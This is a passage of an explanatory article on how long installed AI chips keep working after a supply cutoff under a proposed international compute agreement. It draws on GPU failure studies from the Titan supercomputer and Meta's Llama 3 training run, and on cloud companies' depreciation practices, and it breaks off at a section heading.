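# How Installed AI Chips Delay the Effect of a Supply Cutoff

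## What a chip cutoff stops and what it leaves running

An international compute agreement would limit how much computing its members may use to train AI models, and one possible penalty for breaking the limit is a cutoff of AI chips. Suppose a member trains a model well above the limit, and the others find out and stop all chip deliveries. The member's data centres would keep running as before, because the chips in them arrived months or years earlier and can keep computing without new deliveries as long as they have electricity and cooling.

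At first, the cutoff only keeps the state from adding to its chips. The state loses computing later, once enough of the old chips have failed or become outdated. The lag is the time between the last delivery and the point at which the state has clearly less usable computing, by some stated measure. A long lag weakens the threat of a cutoff, because a government considering a violation can count on using its chips in the meantime.

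### Chips, operations and stocks

AI accelerators, or AI chips, are processors that quickly do the large amounts of arithmetic AI models require. The usual point of reference is the H100, made by the American company Nvidia. Accelerators are used for both training and inference. In training, large numbers of them run together, often for weeks, to adjust a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until it performs well. In inference, they run the finished model to answer requests. Most accelerators can do either, which is a problem for a compute agreement because a state can buy chips for inference with everyone's approval and later use them for training.

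The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) lists the H100's rated speed as 990 trillion FLOP a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Training runs fall short of the rated speed. At half of it, 10,000 H100s would take about 56 hours to perform 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling the paper proposes for any one training run.

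Countries and companies own mixtures of chips, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, with chips compared by their peak number of 8-bit operations per second. Scher and colleagues instead compare chips by 16-bit speed or by an index that multiplies operations per second by the bit length of the numbers (990 × 16 = 15,840 for the H100). These definitions agree for the H100 but can give different results for a chip whose 8-bit speed is not twice its 16-bit speed.

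All the accelerators that a country or company already holds and can run are its installed stock. Deliveries are a flow into that stock, and failures and retirements are a flow out of it:

stock next year = stock this year + deliveries − losses

A cutoff stops deliveries but does not change the installed stock or the rate at which chips are lost. If the state can make its own accelerators, the cutoff only slows the inflow. Ignoring losses, a state with a million H100-equivalents that had been receiving 500,000 a year would still have a million a year after all deliveries stopped, a third fewer than the 1.5 million it had planned for. In practice, losses also shrink the stock, at a rate that depends on how long accelerators last.

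### Why a few firms can stop the supply

Stopping the supply of new AI chips is the feasible part, because a few companies dominate the main steps of production. The website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes the supply chain in notes to its own draft treaty. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, has around 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced logic chips, the kind at the core of AI chips. Most AI chips are made with versions of a single process that probably only two or three plants support. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor, and two or three companies dominate that market. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the plants need to print the finest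 patterns on silicon.

The few governments with authority over these firms could therefore end deliveries to a given country, except for smuggled chips, without much help from the rest of the world. Taiwan's diplomatic status makes it difficult for it to sign an agreement in the usual way, so Scher and colleagues suggest a side arrangement like the one under which Taiwan already admits international nuclear inspectors without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

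How soon a cutoff takes effect depends on which step governments block. If ASML stops shipping chipmaking machines, plants that already have them will keep making chips, so installed machines delay the effect just as installed chips do. The notes on *If Anyone Builds It* recommend stricter rules for manufacturing equipment than for chips for roughly this reason. A chip plant produces chips for many years, whereas selling chips has a "relatively short-term effect" because their life cycle is typically only a few years. A few years is short compared with a halt in AI development that could last decades, but it is very long for a government that wants to punish a training run of several weeks.

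### A worked-out design: the draft of November 2025

Scher and colleagues have proposed one of the more detailed designs for a compute agreement. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI more capable than humans, and they want to postpone artificial superintelligence until someone knows how to build it safely. Under their proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states and at first be the only members of its executive council, each with a veto.

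Training runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. For further training of models that predate the agreement, the ban would start at 10^23 FLOP. For other runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a state would have to report its plans beforehand, give the coalition's technical staff access to the code and data, and obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. The 10^24 limit is strict even by the standards of 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24.

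Enforcing a limit on operations requires monitoring the chips that perform them. Scher and colleagues would allow groups of chips above 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of H100s in 2025) only in monitored facilities, where inspectors would first establish whether the chips were doing training or inference. They reason that an illegal run on a smaller group would be too slow to be worthwhile. This is plausible for the main ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, which 16 H100s would take two years to reach at full rated speed and four years at half speed. The argument is weaker for the lower limit on further training, 10^23 FLOP, which the same chips would reach in about five months at half speed.

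The coalition would also have to find existing chips through supply records, intelligence work, power consumption, whistleblowers and inspections. Scher and colleagues argue that tracking new production would not be enough, even if new chips soon far outnumber old ones, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the world total.

A state that can no longer buy chips falls further behind the states that can each year. But those states' purchases don't raise the number of FLOP in a forbidden training run, so a stock of chips that could do the run last year can still do it this year unless too many have failed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that improved algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, and the state could use the improved algorithms, its stock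 would train more capable models over time even as it lost chips. This is one of their reasons for restricting research as well as hardware.

Only parties to the arrangement could own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised, or the plants that make them. The parallel text on If Anyone Builds It presumes approval for chip sales within party states and bans sales to non-parties. Its notes describe the right to make and hold chips as an incentive to join. A cutoff is part of the same incentive, since a state outside the arrangement loses access to new chips.

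Scher and colleagues do not, however, rely on chip supply to stop a party that breaks the rules openly. They say their detection methods cannot prevent an overt violation. The coalition would first use diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions, one of which could be a chip cutoff, and could then escalate to other ways of disrupting the violator's AI development. Scher and colleagues also accept that leaving chips in place may make the breakout time, the time a violator needs to complete a forbidden run, uncomfortably short. They leave the chips in place anyway because they want people to be able to keep using existing AI models. Members could therefore lawfully hold large stocks of installed chips, and any member that later broke the rules would already have such a stock.

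### Generators and utilities

*Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology*, a September 2025 commentary in Just Security, argues that a seller's power fades after delivery because an AI chip is more like a generator than a utility company. A utility supplies electricity continuously and can raise the price or disconnect the customer. A generator's maker can't control what the owner powers with it, and the owner can later combine it with other machines or replace it. The commentary, also carried by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), was responding to supporters of the Trump administration's recent decision to let Nvidia sell China the H20, a previously restricted chip, in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. They argued that such sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

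For a chip that sits in the buyer's own data centre, the comparison holds on the point that matters most here. The buyer runs whatever code it likes, and the end of sales does not switch anything off. (A chip that needed a periodic permission from its maker would be a different product, much closer to a utility connection.)

This holds less well for the software around the chip. The commentary acknowledges that CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, built up over nearly two decades, ties developers to Nvidia, but argues that they can switch. Anthropic moved most of its computing from Nvidia's chips to other hardware, including Amazon's Trainium, and Google DeepMind now trains its Gemini models on Google's own processors. These examples are good evidence about dependence in ordinary trade but weaker evidence about a cutoff, because both companies had another large supply of advanced chips to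 move to, and a state under a cutoff might not. DeepSeek, which was adapting its software to Chinese chips while still training on American ones, is a closer parallel, and the commentary expects setbacks in that case.

A kilowatt-hour from an old generator is as useful as one from a new generator, but an hour on an old accelerator is worth less to an owner trying to keep up with competitors who have faster ones. The loss matters less to an owner who only wants to finish one forbidden run.

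The utility comparison does apply to rented computing. A customer who uses chips in someone else's data centre over the internet can lose access the same day, so Just Security's commentary recommends that a government wanting lasting leverage rent out computing or sell access to models. The notes on If Anyone Builds It also allow for this, since non-parties could keep renting monitored chips in member states, and the members could withdraw that access. A cutoff's initial effect therefore depends partly on how much of its computing the target rents rather than owns.

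### The diplomatic position in December 2026

No agreement known to be in force limits computing for AI, and no government faces a chip cutoff for breaking one. A compute agreement would make little sense without the United States and China, and the two do talk about AI. After a summit in September 2026, they announced what the Trump administration calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Its main product so far is a plan for each side to warn the other of serious AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed this to Chinese officials in Manhattan shortly before the summit, and his proposal left out chip export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

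Bessent set out the agenda in a speech on 10 November. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Nine days later, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

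Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, quotes Trump as saying that he and Xi both want "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". He doesn't mention a ceiling on training or a count of chips in either remark.

Even the dialogue's status is uncertain. On 21 November, the Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China-US AI dialogue gets under way") that the two sides had agreed to hold the next round on 27 November. On 3 December, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* in The Free Press Journal, drawing on the South China Morning Post, still described the status of the dialogue and the incident mechanism as unclear. It also reported that Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, rejected calls from American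 AI executives to slow development, saying "Development is paramount."

Scher and colleagues propose starting with confidence-building and transparency and adding limits later, and an incident channel would suit that first stage. But Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that US-China relations allow, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

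The existing restrictions on chips are export controls, which Washington imposes on its own authority to protect its technological lead. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* describes them as of late November 2026. Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced processor that Chinese buyers could get under licence, and Bessent said they were ordering few while trying to build up China's own chip industry. The US Commerce Department had also added restrictions on advanced processors in overseas data centres, where Chinese organisations had been renting computing they could not buy.

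## How long accelerators physically last

How fast a stock shrinks after a cutoff depends partly on service life, the time an accelerator works before it fails beyond repair. This is separate from the period over which a company writes a chip off in its accounts. There is little public evidence on service life. The longest good record comes from Titan, a supercomputer that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran from 2012 to 2019. For the H100, the usual estimate is a loss of 9 per cent a year, based on 54 days of a single training run. A shorter estimate of service life, one to three years, comes from an anonymous source.

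### What breaks

Most of the studies below are about GPUs (graphics processing units), the family of chips that includes the H100. Data centres install each GPU as part of a module, a circuit board that holds the processor, its memory, parts that regulate power, and connectors to the rest of the machine. Any of these can fail while the others still work. The module also needs cooling, and heat shortens the life of many of its parts.

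Memory faults are often the easiest to work around. Accelerators store check bits alongside their data, which let the hardware correct one flipped bit and detect, but not correct, two flipped together. Such a double-bit error usually crashes the running job, but the board may work fine afterwards. Nvidia's *Dynamic Page Retirement*, a manual for chips older than the A100 generation, describes how the driver (the software that controls the accelerator) stops using pages of memory that contain bad cells. The board loses a little memory but stays in service. Newer chips replace the faulty row of memory with a spare.

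Connections also fail. Early in Titan's life, excess gold on its connector pins made the solder unstable, and the solder cracked, according to the local news site Oak Ridge Today. About 20,000 of these connectors, each with about 100 pins, linked the machine's accelerators to its ordinary processors. A cracked joint can disconnect an accelerator that otherwise works.

A report that a GPU "failed" may mean that someone restarted it, reseated it, replaced a cable or discarded the module. Only discarding the module reduces the stock of installed chips, and the outcome depends partly on which repairs and spare parts are available.

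### Survival curves and failure rates

Suppose 1,000 accelerators enter service on the same day. Their survival curve shows the share still working at each later age. The annual failure rate is the share of working accelerators lost to failure in a year. If that rate is a constant f, the share surviving after t years is

S(t) = (1 − f)^t

Real failure rates are seldom constant. Hardware often fails more early in its life, because of manufacturing defects, and again near the end, as parts wear out. A rate measured over a few months may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate in year five.

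Some chips also leave service in working order, so their owner never learns how long they would have lasted. The standard remedy, the Kaplan-Meier estimate, counts each chip as a survivor until the day it leaves and then drops it from the calculation. For each age at which a chip failed, the analyst calculates the fraction of chips still under observation that survived, then multiplies these fractions together to get the survival curve. This works if the chips that left were no more likely to fail than the ones that stayed. On Titan they were more likely to fail, because the operators removed boards they expected to fail.

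### The Titan record

The Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge had 18,688 nodes, each with one Nvidia K20X accelerator. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) analyses the service records of these accelerators and their replacements, which cover more than 100,000 GPU-years (one GPU-year is one accelerator in service for a year). Oak Ridge had to rework the machine's GPUs three times, twice for faults in the mechanical assembly and once for faults on the circuit boards. The paper describes the last rework.

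Most of the recorded failures were either double-bit errors or off-the-bus failures, in which the host computer loses contact with the accelerator. A bad resistor on the board caused many failures of both types.

For more than two years, Titan had about one GPU board failure a week, against a forecast of one a day, according to *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* (Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues, 2018). Failures began to rise in the second half of 2015, and at the peak Titan was losing an average of 12 nodes a day. *Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System* (Wang, Oral and colleagues) traces the failures to a resistor of the wrong type on the boards. Silver sulphide formed on the resistor until the circuit broke, and the damage was permanent. Current in the resistor was enough to cause this, even when the board was not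 computing.

The processor itself was sound, but technicians could not easily repair the resistor, so they usually replaced the whole module, which Nvidia had by then stopped making. Oak Ridge eventually obtained enough replacements, some newly manufactured, to change 9,500 boards by July 2017, about half the machine's total. Nvidia chose which boards to change using a model based on their age, position and exposure to heat. When failures peaked, the model's predictions of which boards would fail were over 90 per cent accurate.

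Zimmer and colleagues also give a simplified picture of the machine after the replacements, with five failures a day among the 9,188 old boards and one a day among the 9,500 new ones. Scaling each of these counts up to a year gives very different rates:

| Boards | Failures | Equivalent annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| All, 2013 to mid-2015 | about 1 a week | 0.3% |
| All, at the peak | 12 a day | 23% |
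| Old boards left after the replacements | 5 a day among 9,188 | 20% |
| New boards | 1 a day among 9,500 | 4% |

The bottom two rows probably overstate permanent loss. Min, Hong and colleagues (2023) report in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* that only a few of the new boards ever failed, whereas one failure a day over Titan's remaining two years would have totaled more than 700. Zimmer and colleagues wanted to know how often a large job would crash, and a fault that clears itself can crash a job just as a dead board can.

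Min and colleagues concentrate on the 19,319 boards installed before 2016. Of these, 3,093 had a double-bit failure and 1,127 had an off-the-bus failure, a total of 4,220, or 22 per cent. Over the machine's 100,000 or more GPU-years, that is about 4 per cent a year. This average combines a long period with few failures and about a year with many. It excludes other kinds of failure, which are not in the public data, and it would have been higher if Oak Ridge had left the suspect boards in place. More than 5,000 of the boards it removed had no recorded failure of either type.

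### Why the top of the cabinet was worse

Titan's boards sat in 200 cabinets. Each cabinet had three stacked cages, with eight slots per cage and four nodes per slot. Cold air entered at the bottom and passed over two cages of hot electronics before reaching the top cage.

In the blog post *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke reads the 2020 study's survival curves for the bottom cage, which had the best cooling. More than 95 per cent of the boards there still worked after three years. After six years, more than 90 per cent still worked in the best-placed nodes and more than 60 per cent in the worst-placed. The best-placed nodes therefore lost less than 2 per cent of their boards a year. If about 95 per cent of the boards in the worst-placed nodes also still worked after three years, those nodes lost about 14 per cent a year over the next three, so even in the best-cooled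 cage a low failure rate in the early years did not always continue.

*Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (Clark, Min and colleagues, 2025) estimates how a board's position changed the time to an off-the-bus failure. Its coefficients imply that a board in the bottom cage typically lasted 1.9 times as long as one in the top cage, and a board in the middle cage 1.3 times as long. Within a slot, boards at two of the four nodes had lives about a quarter shorter than those at the longest-lived node.

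The two reanalyses disagree about where in the slot the short-lived pair of nodes sat. Min and colleagues place the pair at the bottom, which is hard to reconcile with their explanation that the lower positions were cooler. The later paper by Clark and colleagues, which shares three authors with the earlier one, places the pair at the top, which fits the physics better. Goedecke also places it at the top.

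Lifetimes also varied between cabinets. Min and colleagues find shorter lives in the rows near a wall, where heat probably escaped less easily. Locations that were bad for one type of failure were usually bad for the other, with an estimated correlation of 0.92. Clark and colleagues then compared the effect of a cabinet's place in the room with that of its place in the computer's network, which affects how work is shared out and so how hard each board runs. Their model gives a probability of only about 0.73 that place in the room mattered more.

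This is good evidence that cooling affects service life, but weaker evidence of how long a board without defects lasts. Off-the-bus failures peaked at around three and a half years, and double-bit failures had the first of their two peaks at about the same age. Min and colleagues suggest that the two peaks may reflect separate causes but have no direct information about those causes. The peak at three and a half years may reflect how long one type of resistor took to corrode more than the age at which GPUs wear out, because nearly all the old boards carried that resistor and entered service at about the same time.

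The early removals make the later part of the curve harder to interpret. Clark and colleagues assume that, for boards that left service without an off-the-bus failure, position did not affect when they left. But Zimmer and colleagues describe a replacement programme that chose boards partly by position. If the boards most likely to fail were removed early, the old batch would look more reliable in years five and six than it was. Goedecke says the original study tries to allow for this, but he did not check how.

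Researchers are still studying the same records. *SSH-Net* (Min, Wang and Chen, 2026) uses them to demonstrate a neural network that predicts when a GPU will fail and from which cause. These later studies improve the account of what happened on Titan but do not add data from a second machine.

### Where the 9 per cent comes from

Meta trained Llama 3 405B, a large language model released in 2024, on 16,384 H100s. Shilov gives Meta's figures for 54 days of this run in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*. The run had 419 unplanned interruptions in that time, including 148 from faults in the GPUs or NVLink, the connection between GPUs, and 72 from faults in the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory. These counts are safer to use than the published percentages, which do not all match them. The published share for GPU faults is 30.1 per cent, but 148 is 35 per cent of 419.

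To get an annual rate, add the two kinds of fault, divide by the number of GPUs and scale 54 days up to a year:

(148 + 72) / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 0.09

Shilov also gives a loss of about 27 per cent after three years, which is three times the annual rate of 9 per cent. But if 9 per cent of the remaining accelerators are lost each year, the three-year loss is about 25 per cent.

If the 220 faults were independent, chance alone would leave the rate between about 8 and 10 per cent. The larger problem is that the calculation counts every interruption as a dead GPU. One fault can stop a job that runs on thousands of chips, whether or not the faulty chip recovers. A single bad board can also cause several interruptions before anyone removes it. On Titan, double-bit errors sometimes occurred in healthy boards, so the operators waited for several errors on the same board before pulling it, and some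 boards ruined a number of jobs in the meantime.

The counts do not include how many of Meta's 220 faults ended with a discarded module. The annual loss was about 4.5 per cent if half did, and a little over 2 per cent if a quarter did.

The 9 per cent figure might also be too low for a chip's whole life. The run lasted less than two months, and Shilov thinks GPUs probably fail more often after a year in service. The count would also miss any chip that died during a test between runs. Still, for the period Meta measured, 9 per cent is best treated as close to an upper limit on permanent losses from these faults.

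### Field data on the A100 and H100

*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) covers a longer period, with two and a half years of errors on Delta, an American supercomputer with A40, A100 and H100 GPUs. The average time between memory errors was more than 30 times as long as for the rest of the GPU hardware. The most vulnerable component was the GPU System Processor, a recently added control unit. Errors on the NVLink connections did not always make a job fail, apparently because the hardware detects bad transmissions and retries them.

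The finding on memory is hard to reconcile with Meta's figures, in which memory caused a third of the 220 faults. Part of the gap may arise because the Delta study counted errors while Meta counted interruptions to training, and part may come from Delta's mixture of chips. The breakdown of faults on one cluster is therefore not a reliable guide to the breakdown on another.

The Delta researchers also simulated larger systems and concluded that operators would need 5 to 20 per cent more capacity than their work requires, to cover for GPUs that are out of action. This margin covers machines that return to work after a reset, so it is not an annual failure rate. A state under a cutoff would have to draw the spare capacity from its existing stock. If it had 100,000 accelerators, it might be able to count on only 83,000 to 95,000 at a time, even before any had permanently failed.

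*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), a wider study by Meta of two of its research clusters, covers failures in hardware, system software and programming frameworks. Only the hardware failures can permanently disable a chip. Likewise, 199 of the 419 interruptions in the Llama 3 run had causes other than the GPUs and their memory. Meta's researchers credit Nvidia's engineers with helping to diagnose failures and develop health checks, so even an operator this large had outside help in keeping its clusters running.

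None of these studies covers Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that followed the H100.

### The claim of one to three years

In October 2024 a much shorter estimate began to circulate. Shilov reported that an investor who posts as Tech Fund had quoted a "GenAI principal architect" at Alphabet as saying that a GPU would last one or two years, and three at most, at the 60 to 70 per cent utilisation typical of cloud data centres. Shilov could not verify who the architect was, but thought the claim plausible because modern accelerators draw 700 watts or more. TrendForce's *Datacenter GPUs May Have an Astonishingly Short Lifespan* (2024) repeated the report without adding evidence.

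Goedecke traced the quotation to what appears to be an interview with an industry insider. Research firms pay insiders hundreds of dollars an hour for such interviews, and the insiders have some incentive to sound sure of themselves. The quotation, "I think the lifespan will be three years at most," is also more tentative than the headlines. Goedecke reasonably asks why someone who knew Google's failure rate would not have given it.

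Suppose half of all GPUs die within two years, which is a generous reading of the claim's "one or two years". At a constant failure rate, that is a loss of 29 per cent a year, and Meta should have lost about 820 of its 16,384 H100s in 54 days. It recorded 220 interruptions from GPU and memory faults, and some of those GPUs surely recovered. The Llama 3 data can't settle the matter alone, though, because GPUs might die later from wear, which two months of training would not show.

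That reply can be checked against older hardware. On Titan, more than 95 per cent of the bottom-cage boards lasted at least three years. Goedecke cites Google's statement that some of its own AI chips were still working at full utilisation after eight years, and a February 2026 statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business that the company had never retired a server with A100s, a chip that went on sale in 2020. Goedecke also found no sign that Oak Ridge ever had to replace the roughly 27,000 GPUs in Summit, Titan's successor, which ran from 2018 to 2024.

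None of these reports shows what share of a group of chips survives to each age. Goedecke points out that Amazon could have kept its servers running with new boards from a stock of spares. The eight-year-old Google chips may be the survivors of a larger group. Titan's GPUs were used less heavily than accelerators in an AI data centre. Wang and colleagues found that only about a fifth of jobs on the machine used the GPUs, although the share among the biggest jobs was about 40 to 80 per cent, depending on the year.

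Even so, if chips lasted only three years under heavy use, working A100s would be hard to find by now, but Goedecke says customers can still rent them easily. The three-year claim is very probably wrong as a general statement about how long chips physically last. It could be roughly right for a bad batch or a badly cooled room, since half of a stock would fail in about three years at the rate of Titan's worst boards. It may also be right about how long a rich company wants to keep a chip, rather than how long the chip works.

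### What different rates would leave

The table applies the formula above to three constant rates of permanent loss. Three per cent is somewhat higher than the rate for the best-placed boards on Titan. Nine per cent is the rate for the Llama 3 run if every GPU and memory fault counts as a lost chip. Twenty per cent is about the rate for Titan's old boards in Zimmer and colleagues' simplified description.

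| Annual loss | Left after 3 years | Left after 5 years | Time until half are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 91% | 86% | 23 years |
| 9% | 75% | 62% | 7 years |
| 20% | 51% | 33% | 3 years |

For a well-run stock of A100s or H100s, the evidence favours something between the first two rows during the first five or six years. This is a judgement from scattered data, because nobody has published a survival curve for either chip. The 23-year figure in the first row should not be taken literally, because it is calculated as if accelerators never wear out.

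### What the data leave out

Titan ran for less than seven years, and most of the newer accelerators are younger than that, so there is little data on failures after about year six. Solder that repeatedly heats and cools can crack, and fans and pumps wear out. If failures rise steeply at some age, a stock of chips bought mostly in one or two years could keep working for a long time and then decline quickly, which the rates in the table would not show.

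Cooling has also changed since Titan, and many of the newest racks use liquid instead of air. This might remove the large difference between the top and bottom of a cabinet, and it might lengthen accelerators' lives generally, given how strongly Titan's failures correlated with heat. But newer chips produce more heat, liquid systems can leak, and their pumps and coolant need maintenance. We can't tell from the failure data of air-cooled machines whether the benefits outweigh these drawbacks.

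The largest gap in the evidence is how clusters run without new replacement parts. Every cluster described here had a supplier. Titan came closest to losing one, because Nvidia had stopped making the boards it used, but Oak Ridge still obtained 9,500 of them. A state under a cutoff would have to repair machines with parts from failed ones, and no published study has followed a large AI cluster maintained that way.

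Titan shows how an operator can get useful work from a stock in which half the boards are unreliable. For a job on 4,000 nodes, Zimmer and colleagues calculate an average of 11 hours between failures if all the boards are old and 57 hours if all are new. Operators save the job's state at intervals and restart from the last saved copy, so a failure does not necessarily end the job. Meta finished training Llama 3 even though the run stopped unexpectedly about once every three hours.

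In July 2017 Oak Ridge began to favour the newer boards for its largest jobs, those using at least a fifth of the machine. Before the change, these jobs accounted for about 55 per cent of the job failures caused by double-bit errors. Their share was 32 per cent in the first three months of 2018, although it rose again in months with many very large jobs. A state under a cutoff could similarly assign its most reliable accelerators to a forbidden training run and use the failing ones for other work.

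## Depreciation and the decision to retire a chip

In ordinary trade, companies usually retire accelerators that still work. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, reports that Google and Microsoft stopped renting out Nvidia's K80 after about seven years, Microsoft stopped renting out the V100 after eight, and Google stopped renting out the P100 after nine. According to Zeoli, none of these chips were retired because they had stopped working. He also reports that six of about 1,000 cards on the Delta supercomputer were physically replaced, a loss of less than 1 per cent a year.

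These companies had newer chips to install instead. A state under a cutoff might not, so it could have reason to keep chips that a cloud company would replace.

People use "lifespan" for at least two periods besides service life. The depreciation period is the number of years over which a company writes off the chip's cost in its accounts. Frontier lifespan is how long developers use a chip design to train the largest new models. An owner deciding when to switch a chip off needs to know its economic life rather than any of these three periods. Economic life is how long the chip is worth running, given its running cost and the alternatives.

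In *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout*, Duffy collects estimates that experts gave CNN in December 2025 of how long AI chips remain useful. Tim DeStefano of Georgetown University expected the chips to break down after about five to 10 years but to be economic for only three to five. David Bader of the New Jersey Institute of Technology expected them to be used for training for 18 to 24 months, then for inference for about five more years. These are opinions rather than measurements, and both men assumed that owners could buy better chips.

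### What the accounts record

Depreciation spreads the cost of a machine over the years in which its owner expects to use it. Most companies use the straight-line method, which charges the same amount every year:

yearly charge = cost / expected life

The accounting scholar Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, gives the example of a $40,000 chip. The annual depreciation expense is $10,000 if the chip is depreciated over four years, or $5,000 over eight. The longer period raises reported profit in the early years, although the company has paid the same amount for the chip.

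Cloud companies began to lengthen their depreciation periods in 2020. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) reports that Amazon moved first, from three years to four that January. Google and Microsoft followed, and all three eventually reached six years. In filings quoted by Hudson Labs, which analyses company reports, Microsoft attributed its change to better technology and to software that let it run equipment more efficiently.

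Amazon partly reversed course in January 2025, when it shortened the depreciation period for some of its servers and network equipment from six years to five. In its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*, Amazon attributes the change to faster technological development. Usvyatsky (2025) reports in *Amazon revises server lifespan amid AI shift, impacting 2025 earnings* that Amazon also decided to retire some equipment early. Meta lengthened its depreciation period to 5.5 years the same month, which cut its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion, according to Hudson Labs.

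| Company | Changes since 2020 | Latest period for servers |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 3 to 4 years in 2020; 5 to 6 in 2024; 6 to 5 for some equipment in 2025 | 5 to 6 years |
| Microsoft | 4 to 6 years in July 2022 | 2 to 6 years |
| Google | Lengthened to 6 years by 2023 | 6 years |
| Meta | From a range of 4 to 5 years to 5.5 in January 2025 | 5.5 years for most |
| Oracle | 5 to 6 years in fiscal 2025 | 6 years |
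| CoreWeave | At 6 years by 2025 | 6 years |

The Oracle figures come from a filing quoted by Behind the Balance Sheet, an investment newsletter. CoreWeave rents out computing almost entirely for AI. SiliconANGLE calls it the outlier among such companies, because Lambda depreciates its equipment over five years and Nebius over four.

These periods cover servers in general, including many without AI chips. Microsoft still used a range of two to six years in its annual report for the year to June 2026, and that range does not show which period applies to accelerators. Amazon and Meta both buy large numbers of Nvidia chips, so their opposite changes in January 2025 probably reflected their plans for the equipment more than how long it works.

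### Burry's charge and the replies

Michael Burry, the investor who predicted the 2008 housing collapse, thinks technology companies depreciate their chips over too many years. In November 2025 he called extending the depreciation period "one of the most common frauds in the modern era" (Ma, 2025, *What happens to old AI chips?*). He estimated that the large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. If he is right, they are reporting as profit some of the money they will need to replace their chips.

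Another critic, Brightman, similarly argues in Fortune (2026) that AI hardware becomes obsolete in much less than five or six years. He counts an asset as obsolete when its revenue no longer covers its purchase price, operating expenses and cost of capital. But a chip can fail this test while earning several times what it costs to run. Switching the chip off doesn't recover the purchase price, so a state that already has the chip can ignore that price when deciding whether to keep running it.

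Ma reports three replies to Burry from the research firm Alpine Macro. Better software can make an A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch. Inference often does not need the newest chips, so a larger number of old ones can do the work. And China's shortage sustains demand for older chips. The software point may not apply in a cutoff, because Nvidia writes much of the software and might have to withhold it from the target.

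Company executives have also defended the longer lives. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in November 2025 that GPUs shipped six years earlier were still running at full utilisation, according to Duffy. In October 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that his company would probably keep using its GPUs for a while after writing them off, and that an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier (Feeley 2026, *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*). Both companies gain if investors believe that chips last.

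Rents are better evidence, because customers pay them. Zeoli reports that the price of an hour on an H100 fell from more than $8 in the summer of 2023 to $1.70 on one-year contracts in October 2025. It then recovered, and the spot price, for immediate use without a long contract, was $2.75 on 14 September 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that H100 rents had risen 35 per cent in 2026 by late October, and that even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than in January. The Russian site ixbt.com, in *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) ("AI returns old Nvidia graphics cards to service"), gives 54 per cent for the H100 from the same data. It may have confused two measures, because its figures for different chips run from 9 to 143 per cent, the same range Asianet gives for the gap between actual rents and a steady six-year decline.

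This is evidence against the idea that an accelerator is worthless after two or three years, but it does not settle the accounting dispute. Rajgopal points out that old chips that still work don't prove that a company has spread their cost correctly, or that the investment earned enough. Zeoli accepts a six-year life but objects to the straight-line method, which charges the same amount every year. He calculates that an H100 bought in late 2023 will earn half of its six-year net income in the first two years. The shortage may also end. H100 rents fell about 23 per cent early in 2026 before they recovered, according to ixbt.com.

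The evidence on rents is the part of the dispute that is useful for analyzing a cutoff. Even if Burry is entirely right about profits, the chips could still be worth running for ten years.

### How long a design trains leading models

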